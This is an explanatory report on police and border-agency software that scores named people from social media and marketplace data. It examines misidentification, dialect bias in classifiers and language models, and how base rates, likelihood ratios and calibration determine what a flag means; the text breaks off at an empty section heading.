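# Human oversight of police AI that scores people from social media and online marketplace data

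## What are these systems, and how does a score reach an officer?

Some police forces and border agencies use software that gathers what people have published online, adds records that companies sell, and scores or ranks named individuals by their apparent connection to crime. The software draws on open-source data, which is information that anyone can see or buy without a warrant, such as public posts and listings. Marketplace data is the part of this that comes from online marketplaces: sale listings, prices, seller histories and reviews. The software produces a risk score, a number or colour that expresses a person's likely involvement in crime. The agency or the vendor sets a threshold, and when a score exceeds it, the system sends an officer an alert, called a flag.

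Such software overlaps with person-based predictive policing, which forecasts who will offend or be harmed rather than where crime will happen. *New Technology, Old Injustice* (Ferris and Lyall, 2025), written for the civil liberties group Statewatch, surveys predictive systems in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain. Most of the systems it describes apply classic statistics to historical data, often police records, and contain no artificial intelligence. Open-source data widen the pool of people considerably, because social media and marketplaces hold data on a large part of the population, while police databases mostly cover people who have already come to police notice.

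### From a post to a flag

In a hypothetical case, a police unit wants to find people who sell stolen bicycles, so it buys a tool that scores sellers.

The software first collects data, which in the invented case means copying every bicycle listing in the region, with its price, photographs and seller's history. Real products collect more. ONYX, which the Australian company Fivecast sells to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), collects public internet content in near real time, according to 404 Media's article *The AI Tools CBP Is Using to Scan Social Media*, which is based on contract documents from 2023. Fivecast advertises that ONYX also keeps content after it has been deleted.

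The next step is to match the account behind a listing to a named person. Babel Street, whose products CBP and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) both use, lets a customer enter a name, email address or phone number and retrieve the associated posts, internet addresses and job history, according to *ICE's Top 10 Surveillance Technologies* (2026), a guide by the campaign group No Tech for ICE. In the invented case, the tool links a seller's account to a man called Daniel Reed because both share a phone number. If that number had changed hands, every later step would be based on the wrong man.

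The software then turns the material into variables, which are numbers or categories it can calculate with. It records whether text contains certain phrases, lists the objects or logos it recognizes in images, and maps who is connected to whom in a social graph. ONYX searches for "risky" keywords and has a logo detector that users can train. CBP documents that 404 Media obtained earlier describe software that detects "sentiment and emotion" in posts. For Reed, the variables are a price well below the usual one, an account less than three months old, and an online connection to someone with a conviction for theft.

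A simple way to compute the score is to give each variable points and add them up. If the low prices count for 30 points, the new account for 20 and the connection for 22, Reed scores 72 out of 100. In some systems, staff choose the points. In others, the software learns from past cases which points best separate those someone labelled as criminal from the rest, though the score on the screen can look the same either way.

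Reed's score produces a flag if the threshold is 70 but not if it is 75. Somebody set the threshold before Reed posted his first listing, by deciding how many alerts a unit can handle and how many mistakes it will tolerate.

Finally, an officer's screen shows a name and a score of 72. Unless it also shows the three entries behind the score, the officer cannot know that 22 of the points came from another person's conviction.

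### Three meanings of a high score

A high score may be a prediction that someone will offend. Exame's *Polícia do Reino Unido desenvolve ferramenta de IA para prever crimes* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by the magazine Wired, describes a British police system that uses historical records to calculate which people are more likely to be involved in future crime. ICE's "Hurricane Score" predicts how likely someone is to miss a required check-in with the agency, rather than a crime, and officers consult it during case reviews, according to Brookings' *How tech powers immigration enforcement*. A product called Beware also made predictions, showing American police a colour for how dangerous a person or address might be.

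A score can instead estimate whether a person was involved in an offence that has already happened, such as whether Reed handled the stolen bicycles. American police and prosecutors used Cybercheck for this purpose, to place suspects near crime scenes.

The score may instead only rank search results by relevance, which helps an analyst decide which files to read first. A person could rank high because a news report names him as a witness.

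Common labels do not distinguish between these meanings. The definition of predictive policing that Ferris and Lyall take from Amnesty International covers scores for whether a person "is or will be" a victim or perpetrator, so it includes both estimates about the past and forecasts. Some screens also show a score for the data itself. Elite, an application that Palantir supplies to ICE, shows a "confidence score" for how recent and accurate a person's information is likely to be, according to University of Michigan STPP's *Understanding ICE Surveillance* (2026). A high confidence score suggests that the person's address is current, but it does not indicate whether they are guilty.

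An officer has to know which of these is on the screen because each calls for a different next step. The officer can test an estimate about a known offence by checking where the person was, what he sold, or whether a serial number matches. A forecast has no offence to investigate yet, so nothing the officer finds today can confirm it. A relevance ranking supports no conclusion about the person until someone has read the material. How often a high score of any type turns out to be right depends heavily on how rare the crime is.

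### Giant Oak Search Technology

The best-documented system for scoring named people from online material is Giant Oak Search Technology (GOST). The main source is 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Database for Finding 'Derogatory' Online Speech*, which is based on documents the American Civil Liberties Union obtained in a freedom-of-information lawsuit. An analyst entered identifiers such as a name, address, email address or country of citizenship, and GOST ranked the person from 0 to 100 for relevance to the user's mission. The analyst could then open the person's entry, look through images from social media and elsewhere, and rate the images with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The same interface gave access to the person's profiles and social graph.

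*Giant Oak brings security screening into the age of AI* (2021), an article in the trade publication SecurityInfoWatch that relies on the company's chief executive, Gary Shiffman, describes the ranking score as the probability that negative news about a specific behaviour is associated with the person. It also describes a separate reliability score, which gives the likelihood that the results concern the right individual. ICE's documents describe the ranking somewhat differently, but neither account defines it as the probability that the person committed a crime.

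An analyst needs both numbers to interpret a result. To take two invented examples, a ranking of 90 with a reliability of 30 would mean that GOST had found damaging material, but probably about somebody else. If the ranking were 20 and the reliability 95, GOST would have found the right person but little of interest. 404 Media's description of ICE's screens mentions only the ranking, so it is unclear whether ICE's analysts saw both numbers.

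Customers could also train GOST on their own concepts. Shiffman's examples ranged from money launderers in Central America to "general illicitness" anywhere in the world. A score of 90 could therefore mean different things under different agencies' settings. The thumbs recorded an analyst's view of a piece of content, not a judgement on whether the person had done anything wrong.

ICE's documents describe the use of GOST at two points in the agency's work. The first was a 2016 pilot, in which ICE wanted to follow visitors' social media from the visa application through their US stay, and to target people from "countries of concern" who might overstay. The pilot was part of a visa programme called PATRIOT, which checks applicants against government databases and returns a red or green light. An officer reviews that result before it goes to the consular staff who decide on the visa. At the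 second point, analysts checked whether a lead was viable before passing it on, and turned to Giant Oak for more leads when colleagues could not find the person.

ICE and the company also worked on the targeting algorithm and on how the system filtered Arabic names. Julie Mao of the legal group Just Futures Law told 404 Media that this raised concern about discriminatory targeting of Arab communities. The work on names could also have been an attempt to reduce mistaken matches, since one Arabic name can have several spellings in Latin script. Both could be true, because the programme would still select people by country even if its matching improved.

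The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE and CBP, had used GOST since 2014. ICE paid Giant Oak more than $10 million from 2017 onward, and a contract between the company and DHS ended in August 2022. Mergr's *Saifr Acquires GOST*, an entry in a database of company deals, dates the sale of GOST to February 2024 and describes the product as a screening tool for financial institutions.

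### A tool that starts from a complaint

Shiffman presented GOST as a way to screen large populations for unknown threats. Software of that type starts with many people and no particular offence, whereas the Dutch police's tool for online trade fraud starts with a victim.

The tool has been in use since September 2019, according to *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, its official entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. Someone who paid for goods that never came fills in a form. The software picks out basic facts, asks the person to confirm them, requests what is missing, and then advises either filing the report or taking another step, such as contacting a legal help desk. Bex (2024), in *AI, Law and beyond*, puts the volume at about 60,000 reports a year, many of which do not concern criminal fraud, since a buyer may only have received the wrong product.

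The system's reasoning follows the criminal code, so a case counts as possible fraud if the buyer paid, the seller did not send the goods, and the seller used deception, such as a false address. *Argumentation-driven information extraction for online crime reports* (Schraagen, Testerink and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which the seller gave a false address but the delivery service left a note that nobody was home. The system can still conclude that there was deception, but it can no longer conclude that the seller sent nothing, and therefore cannot conclude that there was fraud.

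An earlier design used a classifier, a program that learns from past reports which ones to accept. Its performance was promising, but its explanations were of little use in law enforcement. It might give a report a probability of 0.8 because the report contained words such as "never" and "tickets", but the police needed to know that someone had bought tickets and the seller had never delivered them. Any risk score given without reasons has the same weakness.

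Bex reports that the finished tool matched the recommendations of police case workers about 90% of the time. That figure measures agreement with staff, who can be wrong. The tool judges whether a report describes fraud and does not produce a risk score for the accused seller. Complainants may ignore its advice, and the police process every report whatever the tool concluded. In an experiment, the system told more than 1,700 participants that their case was probably not criminal fraud. Without an explanation, 40 to 60% filed a report anyway, compared with 20 to 35% when the advice came with one. Wrong advice could therefore discourage a real victim from reporting, particularly if it is well explained.

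The Dutch police already have a complainant, a payment and an alleged offence before the software runs, whereas in a sweep the software supplies the first reason to look at anyone. The argument for sweeps is that some crimes, such as money laundering, rarely produce a complainant who fills in a form. That is a limit of the Dutch model, but it does not make a sweep's results more reliable.

### Comparable tools in 2026

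Most of the public documentation concerns the United States. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (2026) reports that the DHS inventory of January 2026 lists more than 200 uses of AI, in operation or in development, and that ICE alone added 24, including tools to process tips and review social media. In September 2025, ICE paid $2 million for Tangles, Penlink's social media monitoring product, and a phone-location tool. Tangles can try to identify faces, analyse the sentiment of a target's post and put accounts on a watch list, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE acquires cellphone location data and social media monitoring tools* (2026). ICE also has a contract for software from Zignal Labs, and it already had Babel X, which links social media profiles and location information to a Social Security number, as Truthout's *ICE Just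 Spent Millions on a Social Media Surveillance AI Program* describes.

CBP runs NexisXplore, which DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists as operational since January 2025. It gives analysts possible matches to review by hand, along with phone numbers and email addresses that CBP did not know. The same entry lists pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment and operator training as still in progress. CBP's use of ONYX is less clear. The agency told 404 Media that it does not use ONYX for vetting or processing travel applications, but its contract document lists vetting among the capabilities that ONYX supports.

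These descriptions include matches, dossiers, sentiment readings and watch lists, but no overall criminality score. Public documents don't make clear whether any of the products also computes one. There is even less evidence that police score named people from sale listings. However, the FBI office that runs the terrorist watch list has asked vendors for software to predict which people warrant a closer look, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Pre-Crime AI Plan Would Mine Ordinary Citizen Data To Flag Threats*. The request does not show that such a system is running.

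### Four decisions

Once a score is on the screen, it can influence four increasingly intrusive decisions: whether to look further by reading the posts or checking other databases; whether to approach the person with a visit, a question or a stop; whether to search the person, a vehicle or a home; and whether to make an arrest. Ferris and Lyall report consequences at all four levels from the European systems they studied.

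On paper, most agencies use the software only to decide whether to look further. DHS states that NexisXplore's output is not the sole basis for any action, but it also classes the tool as "high-impact". Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) explains that this category covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Both statements can be true, because an output can carry more weight than anything else in a decision without being its only basis.

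A flag can also lead to a stop, and the stop to a search or an arrest. The US Border Patrol runs an algorithm that flags vehicles by their routes, and agents may pass the flag to local police. PBS's *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with suspicious travel patterns* describes drivers whom officers then stopped for speeding or a dangling air freshener, questioned, searched and in some cases arrested. Those flags came from travel records, but a flag from social media could take the same path. 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* reports that other Border Patrol units analyse financial activity and have local police pull over people who are not suspected of any specific crime. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* notes that the officer who stopped one driver, Olson, could give an obstructed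 licence plate as the reason, while the financial analysis that had prompted the stop remained hidden.

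## How can posts and sale listings mislead a scoring system?

In the invented bicycle case, the software can add up Daniel Reed's points correctly and still be wrong about him. The account may belong to someone else. Even if it is his, the low prices, the new account and the connection to a convicted thief may all have innocent explanations.

### The wrong person

Many people share a name, so matching software also relies on phone numbers, email addresses and home addresses, all of which go out of date. A data broker may still list the previous tenant at an address after a new one moves in. Accounts are no more reliable, because relatives share them, friends sell things for each other, and a thief may take over an old account because its good reviews reassure buyers. A fake account may use the name and photographs of someone who does not know it exists.

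Someone who regains control of a hacked account can delete the intruder's posts, but a tool that keeps deleted content, as Fivecast's advertising says ONYX does, may still hold those posts under the owner's name.

Small error rates add up when a system makes several matches in a row. In a hypothetical example, a system links a listing to an account, the account to a phone number, the number to a name and the name to a police record. If each link is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right in about 81% of cases (0.95⁴), so nearly one file in five contains a wrong link.

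GOST's separate reliability score was meant to warn analysts about this problem. Some newer methods make matching less certain because they do not need a shared identifier. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026) links advertisements by possible traffickers using authorship attribution, which compares writing styles to estimate whether the same person wrote two texts. This could expose a seller who changes phone numbers, but two sellers who copy the same template might look like one author.

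### The wrong meaning

Simple classifiers score a post by its words, with little information about who is speaking to whom. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of tweets that people had labelled for hate speech or abuse. They then tested the classifiers on tweets by users whose language resembled that of mostly black or mostly white neighbourhoods. One classifier labelled 17.3% of the black-aligned tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the white-aligned ones. Nobody had checked those tweets by hand, so part of the gap could reflect real differences in how often the two groups use certain words. When the researchers compared only tweets containing the same keyword, the gap usually shrank but did not disappear.

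Quotation causes similar errors. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) compared the judgements of annotators from the communities concerned with those of Perspective API, Google's tool for scoring toxic comments. Some of the largest differences were over posts that quoted hateful language to discuss it, and a tweet that paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname. The tool reacted to the slur, but the annotators could recognize a quotation or a lyric. A police tool that searches for "risky" keywords could make the same mistake with a fan who posts a violent lyric.

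Human readers also misread posts, sometimes in unexpected directions. *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,851 tweets with images from 173 users connected to Gakirah Barnes, a Chicago teenager who called herself a gang member and was killed in 2014. Two Black Chicagoans with local knowledge labelled every tweet for aggression, loss and substance use. Two social work students, one Black and one white, did the same after training that included a week of observing users from the sample.

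The local experts and the students disagreed about aggression in 19% of the tweets. In about 95% of those cases, the experts saw aggression and the students did not. The experts recognized particular people and places, and knew that "throwing up" a gang's hand sign shows membership while "throwing down" the sign shows disrespect. But when a picture showed a joint and the groups disagreed, the students were nearly always the ones who labelled the tweet as substance use.

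The study therefore does not support the claim that outsiders see threats everywhere. Patton and colleagues suggest that the students may have been reluctant to reinforce stereotypes, whereas for the experts a missed threat could mean the death of someone they knew. A police officer looking for suspects might be more inclined than the students to see a post as threatening. The experts' labels were not a perfect standard either. The two experts disagreed about aggression in 13.4% of tweets, and the study did not test whether any post led to violence.

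Blandfort, Patton and colleagues (2018) trained software on the same tweets to help social workers decide which ones to read (*Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*). Their best model for detecting aggression had a precision of 0.49 and a recall of 0.62. This means no annotator had seen aggression in about half of the tweets it flagged, and it missed more than a third of the tweets in which at least one annotator had seen aggression.

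One of the five text features that counted most towards aggression was "2017". The team had collected the tweets in February of that year, so the feature probably reflected a quirk of the sample. Their image detector also worked much better when an object was the main subject of a picture. Its average precision for handguns, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.74 on the Tumblr images but 0.13 on the Twitter images, where the gun was usually a small part of the scene. Image recognition has improved since 2018, but a vendor's demonstration with clear pictures could still overstate how well a tool handles ordinary posts.

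### The people someone knows

A score might reasonably include a person's contacts, because people who commit crimes together often communicate with each other. *LLM-Empowered Class Imbalanced Graph Prompt Learning for Online Drug Trafficking Detection* (2025) describes a detector that uses whom Twitter users follow and reply to, as well as what they post. Such a detector might flag a dealer who never mentions drugs because of his contacts.

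However, a connection does not show what the relationship is. A dealer's followers can include customers and partners, but also cousins, former classmates, a youth worker and a local reporter. Reed may be connected to the convicted thief because they once played in the same football team.

The Chicago research suggests that most conversation in such a network is ordinary. *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (2018) used 4,936 tweets from Barnes, the people she communicated with most, and other young people from similar neighbourhoods. Annotators labelled 329 of them (about 7%) as aggression, 734 as loss, and the other 3,873 as neither. These are shares of tweets rather than of people, but they suggest that contact with a gang member is weak evidence of taking part in violence.

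Grief can raise a whole network's scores at once. *Expressions of loss predict aggressive comments on Twitter among gang-involved youth* (Patton, Rambow and colleagues, 2018) found more aggressive tweets in the two days after expressions of loss. An outreach worker could use that finding to decide when to visit, but a police system that gave points for expressions of loss would raise the score of everyone who mourned a murdered friend online, including those who only wanted to say goodbye.

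Patton and colleagues, citing a Vice report, write that misinterpreted gestures on Facebook led to the arrest of more than 100 young Black men in New York City, some of whom had no part in the crime under investigation. They do not mention scoring software, so the case shows how investigators can misuse social media rather than how a particular score failed.

### What a sale listing can show

Investigators look for listings that fit a seller who stole the goods, but most of the usual signals also fit an honest seller.

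| Signal | Why a thief might produce it | Who else produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Low price | He paid nothing and wants a quick sale | Someone moving house, or an heir who does not know what the item is worth |
| Many items | He sells the proceeds of several thefts | A reseller, or a family emptying a dead relative's home |
| Repeated models | He steals whatever is in demand, or has part of a stolen shipment | A repairer who specializes in one model, or a shop clearing old stock |
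| New account | The marketplace closed his previous one | Anyone selling online for the first time |

The signals also tend to occur together for innocent reasons. If Reed is clearing his late uncle's workshop, he will probably open a new account and price the bicycles to sell quickly. The software adds points for both the new account and the low prices, as if they were separate reasons for suspicion, but both result from clearing the workshop.

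To find out how useful a signal is, researchers would have to compare how often it appears among thieves and among honest sellers. Aniello and Caneppele (2018) examined 227 news reports of stolen goods sold online and found that the sellers often preferred classified advertisements, which helps explain how thieves work. But because the sample includes only stolen goods, it cannot show how many honest people also sell through classified advertisements. News reports also leave out thieves whom nobody caught.

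There is more research on advertisements for sex, which police search for signs of trafficking. The indicators in *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* include odd prices, inconsistencies between advertisements, and coded payment language, such as an hourly rate after the word "donations" or "roses". Someone who works independently may use the same code to avoid a ban from the platform. *Combatting Human Trafficking in the Cyberspace* (2023), a review of this research, separates studies that predict the risk of trafficking from studies that look for organized activity by connecting advertisements, accounts and phone numbers. A shared phone number may reveal an organizer, but it could also belong to two women who work together for safety.

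High accuracy in such studies can mislead if the labels depend on the indicators. Suppose reviewers mark advertisements as suspicious because they mention "roses". Software that searches for "roses" will then agree with the reviewers almost perfectly, even if none of the advertisers is a trafficker. A better test would use cases that investigators had confirmed by other means, along with advertisers they had cleared.

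Illegal goods are easier to recognize when the text describes them. Tran, Nguyen and Wilson (2026), in *Detection of Illicit Content on Online Marketplaces using Large Language Models*, trained models on 4,178 dark-web pages, some of which offered things like counterfeit credit cards. Meta's Llama 3.2 was clearly better than older methods at sorting pages into 40 categories, but only about as good as them at deciding whether a page was illicit. Recognizing a listing for a stolen bicycle is harder than either task, because it can be word for word the same as a listing for a legally owned one. Even a better language model cannot work out from the advertisement who owns the bicycle. A serial number that matches a theft report would be much stronger evidence than the wording of the listing.

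### Who stays visible

A thief who knows that new accounts and low prices attract attention can buy an old account and charge the normal price. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* describes dark-web vendors who move between marketplaces, sometimes after police seizures and sometimes to avoid detection. Honest sellers have no reason to hide, and most do not know what the software measures. As thieves adapt, a larger share of the people who still match the pattern will be innocent.

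Privacy settings have a similar effect. The Chicago researchers left out private accounts to protect users, but any tool limited to open-source data also misses them, and offenders can take advantage of this on purpose. The software can still catch careless offenders who post stolen goods under their own names. It is likely to do worst against experienced sellers, whom police may most want to find.

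### How past judgements enter the score

Software trained on past cases also learns the habits of the people who labelled them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarizes research in which annotators with higher scores on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Developers can partly correct this. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect toxic sentences without relying on signs of the dialect. It produced substantially fewer false positives for African American English, with little loss of overall performance.

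That correction works only if developers know which bias to look for, and crime labels contain another one. An arrest record shows whom the police caught, which depends on where they looked. Suppose two districts have the same number of sellers, including 100 in each who sell stolen goods. If police catch 50 of them in the first district and 10 in the second, the software will rate sellers in the first as five times as likely to be criminals. Officers following its flags will return to the first district, where they will make more arrests and produce more labels with the same bias.

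Police attention can affect the data even before anyone labels it. *A human-machine partnered approach for identifying social media signals*, a study of grief in Chicago gang territories, took its first search terms from a police list of gang factions. The researchers cited criminologists who consider police gang data reliable, but they also asked residents and local organizations to check the list. Without that check, an outdated police list would determine whose posts the software collects. Police who watch some groups closely can also miss others. Patton and colleagues point out that police failed to notice online threats by Dylann Roof, the white man who killed nine Black churchgoers in Charleston.

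### What large language models change

Unlike keyword tools, large language models can consider a whole conversation, and they recognize far more slang. In a manual check in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defined every queer slang term correctly when given an example sentence and told that the term was slang. Llama 4 Scout got 90% fully right.

Context also helps models recognize toxic remarks that seem harmless in isolation. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) tested four models on 4,500 comments. None recognized "Why did they elect a sick person?" as toxic until the researchers explained that it referred to a politician struggling in an interview. Short descriptions like this raised recall by 12 percentage points on average, although GPT-4.1 still missed 708 toxic comments, compared with 962 without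 context. A police tool that gives the model one post at a time would lose this advantage.

A model that understands a person's words may still judge that person unfairly. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) asked models up to GPT-4 to convict or acquit a defendant in a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and in 62.1% when it was in standard English. Both rates are high, given that the texts contained no evidence of a crime.

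More recent tests have mostly asked about anger, toxicity or hate rather than criminality, so they are only indirect evidence about police use. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 20 messages in both dialects, keeping the content the same, and gave them to 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. All 19 were more likely to call the African American English version angry, by 15 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant for nine. Eighteen also rated it as more toxic. Because the content was identical, the gap cannot come from differences in what people talk about, as it might in the older Twitter studies. However, the messages were artificial, and the tests ended in March 2026, so newer models may behave differently.

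Names had a much smaller effect than dialect. Eighteen of the 19 models rated texts with Black names as more aggressive, but the average difference was only about one percentage point. A police force that tested a model by swapping names could therefore conclude that the model was nearly fair and miss the larger bias against a dialect. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) also found that models from ten institutional and national contexts associated African American English with words such as "shady" and "aggressive".

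Clearer instructions may not solve the problem. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that models sometimes applied a general notion of unsafe content instead of the criterion they were given. They flagged harmless text and missed less explicit hostility. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight systems on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities sometimes use among themselves. No system's labels reliably matched those of annotators from these communities, and all systems did worst on language from Black communities. Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions.

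An officer may therefore receive a well-written explanation for a judgement that depended partly on dialect. Törnberg notes that models' explanations of their answers rarely mention such influences. Rewriting the post in standard English and scoring it again would be a more useful check than asking the model to explain its judgement.

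## What does a high score tell an officer about one person?

The software would flag some honest sellers even if it matched every account to the right person and interpreted every post correctly. How seriously an officer should take a flag depends on how many honest sellers the system scored for each thief.

### One million sellers

In a hypothetical example, a system scores 1,000,000 seller accounts, each belonging to a different person, and 500 of these sellers knowingly sell stolen goods. The base rate, which is the share of scored people who are involved in the crime, is 0.05%.

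The system flags 90% of the guilty sellers, a share called its recall. It also flags 1% of the honest sellers, and these flagged honest sellers are called false positives.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty sellers | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Honest sellers | 9,995 | 989,505 | 999,500 |
| All sellers | 10,445 | 989,555 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged people who are actually involved. Here it is 450 out of 10,445, or 4.3%, so an officer who picks a flagged person at random has about a 1 in 23 chance of picking a thief.

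The vendor could truthfully advertise the system as 99% accurate, because it classifies 989,955 of the million sellers correctly. A program that never flagged anyone would be more accurate, at 99.95%.

The 1% error rate is the chance that the system flags an honest seller. An officer could also easily misread it as the chance that a flagged seller is honest, which is more than 95%. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) describes the same problem in air passenger screening.

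A flag raises the chance that a person is guilty from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 23. But if each flag takes half an hour to check, one officer would need about three years to get through the list, and most of the people on it would be innocent.

A higher threshold would shorten the list. If the system then flagged 40% of the guilty sellers and 0.1% of the honest ones, it would produce 200 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones. Precision would rise to about 17%, but the system would miss 300 guilty sellers instead of 50.

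### A thousand sellers whose listings match thefts

The police could instead start with reported thefts and score only the 1,000 sellers whose listings match a stolen item. If 200 of them are guilty, the base rate is 20%. The same software, with its original error rates, would flag 180 of the guilty sellers and 8 of the 800 honest ones, which gives a precision of 95.7%.

That figure is too optimistic because it is calculated as if the system still flagged only 1% of honest sellers. In the full million, the system can easily clear most honest sellers because they sell things like prams, books and old sofas. The honest sellers in the smaller pool are there because they offer the same model of bicycle, in the same area, soon after a theft, so they are harder to distinguish from thieves. If the system flags 10% of them, it produces 80 false positives alongside the 180 correct flags, and precision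 falls to 69%.

Medical researchers call this kind of change the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that a test developed among people at higher risk typically misses more cases but raises fewer false alarms when doctors use it on people at lower risk. Moving from a million ordinary sellers to a pool of suspects is a move from lower to higher risk, so false alarms should become more common. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* attributes some of the variation in false alarms to other conditions in patients without the disease. Similarly, a house clearance can make an honest seller look like a thief.

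A police force cannot apply an error rate from a vendor's test to its own list of suspects. It would have to measure the rate among people on that list whom investigators had cleared.

### The same calculation with odds

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a flag falls on an involved person than on an uninvolved one. In the first example it is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. Multiplying the odds before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it:

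odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The odds that a seller is guilty are 500 to 999,500, or 1 to 1,999, before the flag and 90 to 1,999 after it. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of both, so after the flag it is 90 out of 2,089, or again 4.3%.

The formula also works backwards, to find how strong a flag would have to be. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, derives the minimum ratio for a desired precision *p* at a base rate *b*:

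required likelihood ratio = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)/*b*

For a flag to be right at least half the time, the ratio must be at least 9 when the base rate is 10%, about 32 when it is 3%, and 99 when it is 1%. In the example of a million sellers, the ratio must be at least 1,999.

The invented ratio of 90 is much higher than the ratios of about 2 to 6 that Pollanen estimates for tools American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent offence before trial. For one of these tools, COMPAS, he calculated a ratio of 4.3 from public data on 4,743 defendants in Florida. About 17% of those defendants counted as violent reoffenders, and 47% of the high-risk labels were correct. At a base rate of 3%, which is more typical of violent re-arrest before trial, the same ratio would make about 12% of the high-risk labels correct.

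Those tools use criminal records to forecast behaviour, so their results do not show how well a score based on sale listings would estimate who has already committed a crime. The results are still a reason to question a vendor's claim of a very high ratio.

The ratio can also differ between groups. Pollanen models two groups in which 3% of people will commit a violent offence, and in which the offenders have the same number of risk markers, such as earlier arrests. Among people who will not offend, each marker applies to 15% of the first group and 35% of the second, which is policed more heavily. With ten such markers and the same threshold for both groups, 64% of the people flagged in the first group will offend, compared with 11% in the second. These results are calculated from assumed numbers, and real markers are less tidy. But a seller score that adds points for knowing someone with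 a conviction, as Reed's did, could have the same effect in a heavily policed district, where honest people are likely to know more people with convictions.

### Evidence from outside the listing

An officer can raise the 4.3% with corroboration, which is evidence of involvement from outside the data behind the score. For example, the officer could check a bicycle's frame number against the register of stolen bicycles. Suppose this check finds a match for 80% of guilty sellers and 0.4% of honest ones, a likelihood ratio of 200.

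Among the flagged sellers, 360 of the 450 guilty ones and 40 of the 9,995 honest ones would also have a match. A flagged seller with a match would therefore be guilty in 360 of 400 cases, or 90%. The 40 honest sellers might include people who bought a stolen bicycle in good faith, or whose frame number someone mistyped.

Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the flag and the match are independent both among guilty sellers and among honest ones, and they may not be. For example, an honest dealer in used bicycles has many listings, which attract flags, and is also more likely than most people to buy a stolen bicycle unknowingly. If the check found a match for 2% of the flagged honest sellers instead of 0.4%, about 200 honest sellers would have both a flag and a match, and the chance that a seller with both is guilty would drop from 90% to 64%.

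Rereading the listing adds much less. The system flagged Reed partly because his prices were low, and it flagged many honest sellers for the same reason. If 95% of flagged thieves and 95% of flagged honest sellers have low prices, a low price has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. An officer who agrees that the bicycle looks suspiciously cheap may feel that there are now two sources of evidence against Reed. Treating that impression as a second flag with a ratio of 90 would wrongly raise the apparent chance of guilt from 4.3% to 80%.

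Rereading is still useful for finding mistakes. The officer might see that the software compared the price of a child's bicycle with the prices of adult bicycles, which would be a reason to discard the points based on that comparison.

A long list of matches can create the same false confidence. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that checks 1,000 attributes, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching. The chance that someone matches 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, it will flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people. An officer who sees only the 15 matches might wrongly rule out coincidence.

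That calculation assumes the attributes are independent. Pollanen shows that overlapping attributes behave like a smaller number of independent ones. A new account and low prices overlap, for example, when someone opens an account to sell off the contents of a workshop.

### What "92 out of 100" means

A score is calibrated if it matches the percentage of people with that score who are guilty. If investigators could establish the truth about everyone who scored 92 and found that about 92% were guilty, the score would be calibrated at that point. If 30% were guilty, it would not be, even if a higher score always meant a higher chance of guilt.

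Many scores are not meant as probabilities. Reed's 72 was a sum of points, and doubling every point value would have produced 144 without changing anything about him. Another system might report a percentile, where 92 means a person scored higher than 92% of the others. Of the million sellers, 80,000 would score at least that high. Even if that group included all 500 thieves, fewer than 1% of its members would be guilty.

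Avon and Somerset Police, the English force that covers Bristol, says on its *Data science* web page that none of its models calculates a likelihood or probability, and that a risk score only supports an officer's judgement. Yet the force describes one model's output as the "risk of reoffending", which many readers would take to be a probability.

Developers can often correct the scale by finding what percentage of people with each score were involved in past cases and displaying that instead of the raw number. An accurate 4% would be considerably better than an unexplained 92. However, Pollanen proves in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* that correcting the scale without changing people's order leaves the likelihood ratio at each corresponding threshold unchanged, so the system gets no better at telling thieves from honest sellers.

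Calibration also depends on who is scored. If developers calibrated the seller score on the pool of 1,000 suspects and the police then used it on all one million sellers, its percentages would be far too high.

The precision of all flags is an average across everyone flagged. If the threshold is 70, a seller who scores 99 may be much more likely to be guilty than one who scores 71. An officer should therefore ask how often people with similar scores in the same kind of search turned out to be involved.

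### Avon and Somerset Police

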